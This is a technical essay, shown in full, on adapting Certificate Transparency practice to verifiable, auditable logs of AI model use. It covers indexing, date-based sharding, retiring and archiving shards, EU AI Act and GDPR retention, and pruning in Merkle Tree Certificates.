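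A separate index avoids this. In Transparency-Dev's *Verifiable Index*, an experimental design, a fixed rule turns each entry into one or more search terms, and the index lists the positions of the entries under each term. The index has its own top hash, which anyone can check by downloading the log and applying the same rule. After that, other people can look up a term and get a proof that the list is complete. The rule can use only what is in the entry, so an index by purpose needs a purpose code that is readable, not hidden under a salted commitment.

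*Server Monitoring of Merkle Tree Certificates* (McMillion, 2026) proposes such indexes for website owners, who would otherwise have to download terabytes of certificates or trust a search company that nobody audits. It puts the top hashes of the indexes in the log itself. Each log entry also includes a count of the sets of top hashes added so far, so a reader can find the latest set by repeatedly halving the part of the log left to search, which takes about 40 steps in a log of 912 billion calls. The AI company's entries would need the same counter, which might add another 8 bytes to each.

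An index can't correct a false label, and insiders may learn which models and purposes attract attention, so the auditor should choose some of the sessions to read at random. For example, a program could read all 1,000 sessions that used the unreleased model and a random 3% of the other 99,000, just under 4,000 sessions a day. If 100 of those 99,000 sessions were bad, the program would have a 95% chance of reading at least one of them.

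## Splitting the log by time and retiring old parts

A log that only grows costs more to store every year and takes a new monitor longer to copy, even though most of its entries are old. Certificate log operators therefore split their logs into shards by date and switch off the old ones. An AI company could do the same, but it would have to choose a different date to split by and make sure no records went missing between shards.

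### Shards for certificates

A certificate's shard depends on when the certificate expires. Suppose an authority issues two certificates on 1 November 2026. One is valid for six days and goes into the shard for the second half of 2026. The other is valid for 90 days, so it expires on 30 January and goes into the shard for the first half of 2027. By the end of a shard's period, every certificate in it has expired, so browsers no longer need the shard. If operators split the log by issue date, they would have to keep the 2026 shard running well into 2027 for certificates that were still valid.

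DigiCert's *Scaling CT Logs* (2018) explains why operators wanted this. Some early logs had reached 300 million certificates. As a log grew, it cost more to run and became harder to maintain, and a failure could affect more certificates. Opening a second log helped little, because anyone could copy the first log's certificates into it and Chrome's rules did not let the operator refuse them. If a log has a date range, its operator can reject certificates outside that range.

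Chrome has allowed shards since 2017. O'Brien (2020), in *Proposal to require all new CT Logs be sharded annually*, wanted to make them compulsory for new logs. Operators could then limit the size of their logs, browsers and certificate authorities could predict when each log would start and end, and monitors would have less to store. A busy one-year shard held about a billion certificates at the time, which seemed manageable. Andrew Ayer, who runs a certificate monitor, agreed but asked Chrome to keep permitting periods shorter than a year in case the web grew. O'Brien saw a drawback, since some authorities update their list of logs by hand and would have to do so more often.

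The web has grown, and many operators now use six-month shards. Let's Encrypt (2025) switched because its databases were getting too big. By June 2026, the largest six-month shard had reached 1.93 billion entries (Valsorda, 2026), nearly twice as many as a full-year shard held in 2020.

Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* (January 2025 wording) requires a shard to cover no more than one calendar year and recommends, but does not require, that it cover at least six months. It also recommends that an operator's shards leave no gaps and extend three to four years ahead. In *Update to Chrome's CT Log Policy*, DeBlasio (2025) describes the October 2025 changes as mainly about incidents. Cloudflare still runs one-year shards.

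Opening new shards on time takes coordination. *Call for 2027 Log Shards* (DeBlasio, 2025) asked operators to submit theirs by 1 August 2025 and warned that late ones would leave the whole web with fewer logs to fall back on. On 7 November, about three weeks before authorities could start issuing certificates that expired in 2027, only one operator's new shards were usable on Apple's list, and six more operators' shards were due to follow before that date. Bailey Basile of Apple complained of having to announce every year, "URGENT: The Internet is about to break".

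An AI company with a single log would have no other operator to fall back on. If the next shard wasn't ready when the old one closed, the company would have to stop its models or run them unlogged. It should open and test each shard weeks in advance.

### Choosing a date for a model query

A query has no expiry date, so the operator has to split the log by the time of each entry, the start of its session, or the date the company plans to delete the record.

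Suppose a session with an unreleased model starts at 11:30 p.m. on 30 June 2027 and ends at 2:10 a.m. The operator writes an opening entry, interim entries at 12:30 and 1:30, and a closing entry. The log is split into half-year shards. The company keeps records of ordinary sessions for six months and records of sessions with unreleased models for five years, counted from the start of the session.

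| Split by | Shard for the opening entry | Shard for the other three | Last day the opening entry's shard accepts entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of entry | first half of 2027 | second half of 2027 | 30 June 2027 |
| Start of session | first half of 2027 | first half of 2027 | 1 July 2027 |
| Deletion date | first half of 2032 | first half of 2032 | 1 January 2032 |

Splitting by time of entry is simplest for the log server, but it separates the opening entry from the rest of the session. If the company deletes whole shards on schedule, the opening entry will disappear six months before the others. Each later entry contains a hash of the one before it, so an investigator could tell that an entry was missing but not what it contained.

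Splitting by deletion date is closest to the method for certificates, since everything in a shard becomes useless at about the same time. But the shard in the example would also receive ordinary sessions from the second half of 2031, because their six months end in the first half of 2032. So it would have to stay open for years, and nobody could confirm its final contents until 2032. A company with two retention periods would do better to run a separate series of shards for each, split by session start.

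If sessions are assigned to shards by start time, the old shard has to stay open for as long as a session can last, which is 24 hours under the limit suggested earlier. An operator could try to use that extra day to add a session with a false start time. To prevent this, monitors should accept opening entries in the old shard only until a few seconds after midnight, and only interim and closing entries after that.

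If the average session lasted 30 minutes, about 2,000 staff sessions would be open at midnight. That is a tiny share of the 18 million sessions in a half-year shard, but 2% of a one-day shard. The server could end every open session at midnight and start a linked one. For staff, this would add about 4,000 entries, which most log software could write within seconds. The whole service would have about 5 million open sessions and need more than 10 million entries at once. Writing them would take over 14 minutes at the 12,000 entries a second that TesseraCT reached in tests.

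Some records may not fit any shard. In the 2020 discussion, Alex Cohn suggested an open-ended shard in case an authority mistakenly issued a certificate with an expiry date far in the future. O'Brien answered that browsers would reject that certificate. But a model call with the wrong date has still happened, so the log server should set the time itself and put any record that doesn't fit into a catch-all shard.

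### Splitting by customer, model, region or hash

Before Chrome allowed date ranges, Hadfield (2016) asked in *Advice sought on pragmatic (and policy-compliant) ways to divide a root set* how to divide certificates between two logs. One idea was to put Let's Encrypt's certificates in one log and everyone else's in the other. But an older authority, IdenTrust, had vouched for Let's Encrypt, so any log that accepted certificates under IdenTrust would also have to accept Let's Encrypt's. The operator could instead list all the other authorities under IdenTrust individually, but would then have to track every new one.

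Rob Stradling suggested dividing certificates by their hash, which would give logs of nearly equal size. Most people in the discussion preferred to close a log when it became too big and start another. Starting a new log also has the advantage of replacing the signing key from time to time.

Each of these methods has a counterpart for model use:

| Split by | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | The company can delete a customer's whole log when the contract ends | Sizes vary enormously, and each log's size reveals how much the customer uses the models |
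| Model | Auditors can concentrate on the most dangerous models | One session may use several models, and a secret model may have no log |
| Region | Records can stay in the country whose law requires it | A person or an agent may work in several regions |
| Hash of the session ID | Logs are about the same size | An investigator has to search every log for one person's sessions |

Splitting the staff log by model is probably unnecessary, because the log gains only 1 GB a day and an auditor can already pick out the entries for an unreleased model. A separate log makes more sense if those entries are kept longer than the rest. For the whole service, the company needs several logs anyway to keep up with the rate of new entries. It could choose the log for each entry by hashing the account pseudonym instead of the session ID, which would keep each person's sessions in one log until the pseudonym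 changed.

Combining ways of splitting the log multiplies the number of shards. Four models, three regions and two half-years make 24 shards a year, and a monitor has to track all of them. In the 2016 discussion, Ben Laurie proposed a "log group", a set of logs that together must accept every valid certificate, with the operator deciding which log takes each one. An AI company's shards need the same guarantee, because a monitor can't check for missing records unless every record belongs in some shard.

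### What a split saves

Splitting a log in half makes each inclusion proof one hash shorter:

log₂(n/2) = log₂ n − 1

The saving is 32 bytes. The table shows the longest proof and the shard size for each shard length, at one entry per call and 232 bytes per entry.

| Length of shard | Staff access: proof | Staff access: size | Whole service: proof | Whole service: size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 31 hashes | 423 GB | 40 hashes | 212 TB |
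| Six months | 30 hashes | 212 GB | 39 hashes | 106 TB |
| One month | 28 hashes | 35 GB | 37 hashes | 18 TB |
| One day | 23 hashes | 1.2 GB | 32 hashes | 580 GB |

Even switching from one-year to one-day shards shortens each proof by only eight hashes, or 256 bytes. If the operator then combines the 365 daily top hashes in another tree, each proof needs up to nine more hashes, so it can be one hash longer than with one-year shards.

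A better reason to split is that the company can delete old entries a shard at a time. It has to keep the whole shard until its newest entry is old enough, so if each shard covers L months and the company must keep entries for R months, the oldest entry stays for

L + R

With R = 6, the company keeps entries for up to 12 months with half-year shards and up to seven months with one-month shards. The whole service would hold up to 212 TB of entries and hashes with half-year shards, and 123 TB with one-month shards. The difference in cost is small, but with one-month shards the company also keeps some people's records for five months less.

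Smaller shards are also easier to monitor and repair. Someone who starts auditing staff use can begin with the current half-year instead of ten years of entries, and a corrupted disk damages one shard rather than the whole log.

### Shards with the wrong dates

In October 2024, Let's Encrypt was running a new shard called Willow 2025h2b, meant for certificates expiring in the second half of 2025, but its end date was set in 2026. In the discussion of Valsorda's software announcement, *Static CT API v1.0.0-rc.1 and Sunlight v0.3.1* (2024), Ayer reported that the shard contained a certificate expiring on 24 July 2026. The shard's date range was too long for Chrome's rules.

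Ayer had also misread the date. The shard began and ended mid-month, so he had concentrated on the day and month and entered 2025 as the year in his own monitor. He noticed only when the monitor warned him about certificates outside the range. Let's Encrypt had chosen the odd dates to avoid changing shards during the New Year holiday or on a weekend, and to keep its logs from all changing at once. Browsers did not yet trust the shard, so Let's Encrypt could simply replace it. Let's Encrypt also added an automatic check that each shard covers about six months.

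A smaller mistake at DigiCert did more damage. The company had told Apple and Google that two of its logs would accept certificates expiring up to 1 July 2026, but had set the logs to accept them up to 7 July. According to SSLMate (2025), a certificate-monitoring company, nobody noticed for almost a year. Then the certificate authority GoDaddy began submitting certificates that expired between those dates. Ayer (2025), in *Wyvern 2026h1 contains certificates beyond expiry range*, counted 5,079 of them. Apple's devices used the published date and rejected the affected certificates, so visitors to some websites saw an error. The same day, DigiCert changed its logs to match the published dates.

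An AI company could make either mistake. If its log server and its auditors used different dates, the auditors might look for a week of records in the wrong shard, or reject them as out of range. In the Willow discussion, several log and monitor operators wanted each log to publish its dates in a machine-readable file so that people wouldn't have to copy them by hand. The company should generate such a file from its log server's settings.

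### Records that vanish between shards

A consistency proof covers only one tree. It can show that nobody has removed an entry from the June log, but not that the July log begins where the June log stopped. If June's auditor asked about a session that started around midnight on June 30, a dishonest operator could say it was in the July log, and tell July's auditor it was in the June log. The operator could also delete an entire shard and deny it ever existed.

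To prevent this, the operator should sign a closing statement for each shard, giving its dates, final number of entries and final top hash. Let's Encrypt publishes most of this for Willow 2025h2d, the version of the shard that eventually covered the second half of 2025. It lists the top hash and a final size of 144,660,325 entries. A monitor that has downloaded that many entries and computed the same hash knows it has the whole shard.

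The operator should also write the final tree head into the next shard. Suppose the eight-entry toy log is shard 1 and closes with the top hash 53. Shard 2 then contains an entry with the shard number 1, the size 8 and the hash 53. If the operator later changed entry 6 of shard 1 and the top hash became 82, the two shards would no longer match. If the operator changed the entry in shard 2 as well, shard 2 would no longer match the tree heads that auditors had saved since. If the shards are numbered consecutively, a missing shard leaves a gap in the numbers.

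When shards overlap for a day, the new shard is in use before the old one closes. The operator can write the old shard's latest tree head into the new shard when the overlap begins, and its final tree head when the old shard closes a day later.

A shard can also link forward to the next one so that monitors can find it. Sigsum (2021), a project that develops transparency logs, sketched a system in which the current shard records a signed description of the next. Without this record, the parties that countersign tree heads might all move to the new shard while an isolated monitor, unaware of it, kept watching the old one.

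A company with shards for different models and regions would have many such chains, so it would be easier to record all of them in a small master log. With four models and three regions, 12 shards are open at a time. If the operator writes each one's tree head into the master log every minute, that comes to

12 × 525,600 = 6.3 million entries a year

At 200 bytes each, the shards' tree heads take up 1.3 GB. The company then only has to send outsiders the master log's tree head. To check one call, an auditor needs one proof that connects the call to its shard's tree head and a second proof, of at most 23 hashes, that connects the shard to the master log.

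If a whole shard disappears, the master log still shows when it existed and how many entries it had. It can't restore those entries or reveal a shard that the operator never listed, so auditors still need an outside copy and the comparison with computing time.

### Retiring a shard

In *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2*, Valsorda (2026) describes retiring a certificate shard whose dates had passed. On 13 January the log stopped accepting entries and published its final tree head. He wanted to store a copy at the Internet Archive, but the shard exceeded the Archive's limit of 1,100 GB per item, so he shared the copy by BitTorrent instead. On 19 January he took the shard offline.

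Ayer objected because Chrome still listed the log as usable. New monitors could not easily check that the shard contained no still-valid certificates, and existing monitors would raise false alarms, which lead people to ignore real ones. Valsorda thought a frozen log and an offline one were almost equivalent, since existing monitors had already been able to check the final contents, but he made the entries readable again. DeBlasio, speaking for Chrome's team, confirmed that operators must keep a log running while Chrome lists it as usable, and said Chrome was working on removing expired shards automatically after a week.

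Pim van Pelt of IPng Networks proposed a slower schedule, in which the operator would keep entries readable for at least 28 days and wait 45 days before deleting them. Even that may be too fast for a small monitor. Kurt Roeckx, who ran one, was still working through some of the 2025 logs and was about to give up on them for lack of resources.

Valsorda's argument is reasonable for certificates because nobody can use them after they expire. But with a model log, an investigator may only find out years later that a certain employee was worth looking into, and the monitors that checked the shard while it was open would not have known what to look for.

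On 26 May 2026, DigiCert announced that it would switch off its old 2024 and 2025 logs on 4 June (Roos, 2026). Valsorda already had copies of all of them except two shards for the second half of 2025. Copying each shard would take 4 million requests, or about a month and a half at one request a second, which was his guess at DigiCert's limit. The evening before the shutdown, DigiCert agreed to keep the two shards online and raised the limit to five requests a second for each of its servers. Valsorda downloaded from several servers at once and had both shards by 8 June. Roos promised more notice in future.

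The records survived because a volunteer asked for them and the operator agreed to help. An AI company trying to hide something would not be so cooperative, and outsiders could not copy a private log without its permission. If the auditor's agreement allows reading at four times the log's growth rate, a new auditor would need six weeks to copy a six-month shard. It is safer to rely on an outside custodian that already has every entry. The company should be allowed to delete a shard only after the custodian signs a statement that its copy produces the final top hash.

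*Archiving Certificate Transparency Logs* (Valsorda, 2025) describes storing old logs as zip files of about 16.8 million entries each. Every file includes the tree head and the upper hashes, so a reader can verify one file without downloading the rest. The first sample, a small DigiCert log from 2018, had 90.8 million entries and took up 61.2 GiB in six files, or about 720 bytes per entry. A few months later, *An update on Google-hosted Mirrors* (Boneff, 2026) announced that Google would switch off its own copies of old logs and directed readers to the Internet Archive. Operators who want to preserve newer logs will have to archive them themselves.

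The same format would suit a log of staff use, although the copies would have to stay with the custodian. At 232 bytes per entry, each file would be about 3.9 GB and cover just over three days of calls. Someone investigating a single night could open just one or two of the 55 files in a half-year shard.

### Legal retention periods

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Organisations that use such systems have a similar duty. Other laws, especially data protection law, can change the period, and banks keep these logs as part of the records that financial rules already require.

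High-risk systems include those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at a school. A general chatbot does not count as high-risk just because it is powerful. The Act exempts systems that companies develop solely for scientific research, and most research and testing before a product goes on the market, so staff experiments with an unreleased model would usually fall outside the six-month rule.

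The Act requires logs to record events that help identify risks and monitor how the system is working. It does not require hash trees or a copy of every prompt. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the logs must include the start and end of each use, which the opening and closing entries of a session already provide.

The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to high-risk uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest. A company should check the amended text before relying on either set of dates.

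However, the GDPR does not allow a company to keep personal data for longer than it needs. It sets no fixed limit, so the company has to justify the period it chooses. Keeping logs of unreleased models for five years is easier to justify than keeping everybody's chats for that long.

A court can also interrupt the deletion schedule. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT outputs that it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and others. If a company deletes whole shards at a time, an order covering one customer could force it to keep everyone's records, unless it can first copy out the ones the order covers.

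### One long log with its oldest entries removed

*Merkle Tree Certificates*, a proposal to build logging into the certificate, offers an alternative to shards. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) announced a programme to protect Chrome's certificates against quantum computers, and pointed to a new IETF working group that is developing such methods. Signatures that can resist a quantum computer are large. One common type takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a current one, and a certificate with two log timestamps needs at least three signatures.

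In the July 2026 draft by Benjamin and colleagues, each certificate authority runs its own log. It adds the details of a new certificate to the log, signs the result, and asks outside parties to check that the log has only grown and to sign it too. The certificate includes an inclusion proof. Entries stay small because they contain no signatures and only a hash of the website's key. An AI company's log would resemble this design more than an ordinary certificate log, since only the company would add entries.

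**Proofs for one interval.** The draft shortens proofs by using subtrees, which are smaller hash trees over part of the log. Two subtrees can cover any run of consecutive entries, though they may also include a few earlier ones. In the toy log, suppose entries 2 to 6 arrived on Tuesday. Hash 83 covers entries 1 to 4 and hash 38 covers entries 5 and 6, so together they cover all of Tuesday and one entry from Monday. To prove that entry 6 arrived by the end of Tuesday, the operator needs to supply only 27, the hash of entry 5, because 27 and entry 6's hash, 51, combine to give 38.

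Benjamin and colleagues estimate the size of these proofs from the 558 million active certificates of one large authority. If each certificate lasted seven days and its owner replaced it after three quarters of that time, the authority would issue a new one every 126 hours:

558 million ÷ 126 = about 4.4 million certificates an hour

If the authority signs the log every two seconds, each interval has about 2,500 certificates and a proof needs 12 hashes, or 384 bytes. Browsers could also download trusted hashes in advance, for example for each hour of the past week. A proof for a one-hour interval needs 23 hashes, or 736 bytes, but the certificate then needs no signatures. The browser would store at most 338 hashes for that authority, or about 11 KB.

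For a log of staff calls, an auditor could save the hashes that cover each day. A year's worth is at most 730 hashes, or 23 KB. Each day has about 5 million calls, so a proof for one call needs at most 23 hashes, the same as in a one-day shard. But all the calls are still in one tree, and no record can disappear between one day and the next.

To keep the log from growing forever, the operator can remove its oldest entries, which the draft calls pruning. The operator publishes the position of the oldest entry still available and keeps just enough hashes to represent the removed entries. If it removes entries 1 to 5 from the toy log, it has to keep the hashes 83, which represents the first four entries, and 27, which represents the fifth. The proof for entry 6 still works as before because it consists of 27, 94 and 83.

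The operator has to keep at most one hash per level of the tree. If it removed a full year of calls from the whole service, that would be 40 hashes, or 1,280 bytes in place of 212 TB. The operator can also prune daily instead of waiting for a shard to end, so entries need to stay only about a day longer than the retention period.

However, an auditor needs to save a newer tree head before the operator prunes past its old one. Suppose an auditor last saved a tree head when the toy log had three entries. The consistency proof described earlier used the hashes 35, 80 and 76, and the operator has now discarded all three, so the auditor can no longer check that today's log grew out of the one it saved. The draft requires operators to provide consistency proofs only between tree heads that extend past the removed entries, so a company should warn its auditors before each pruning and let them save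 a current tree head first.

Pruning also has to remove entries in order, oldest first. If a record from January has to stay for five years, the operator can't remove anything after it, even if the later records could be deleted after six months. So the company would need one long log for each retention period, just as it would with shards.

A court order covering a few old entries is easier to handle, because the company can copy those entries and their inclusion proofs to a separate store and then prune the log. In the toy log, if the company saved entry 2 with the hashes 14, 65 and 72, an investigator could still compute the signed top hash, 53, after the operator removed the first five entries.
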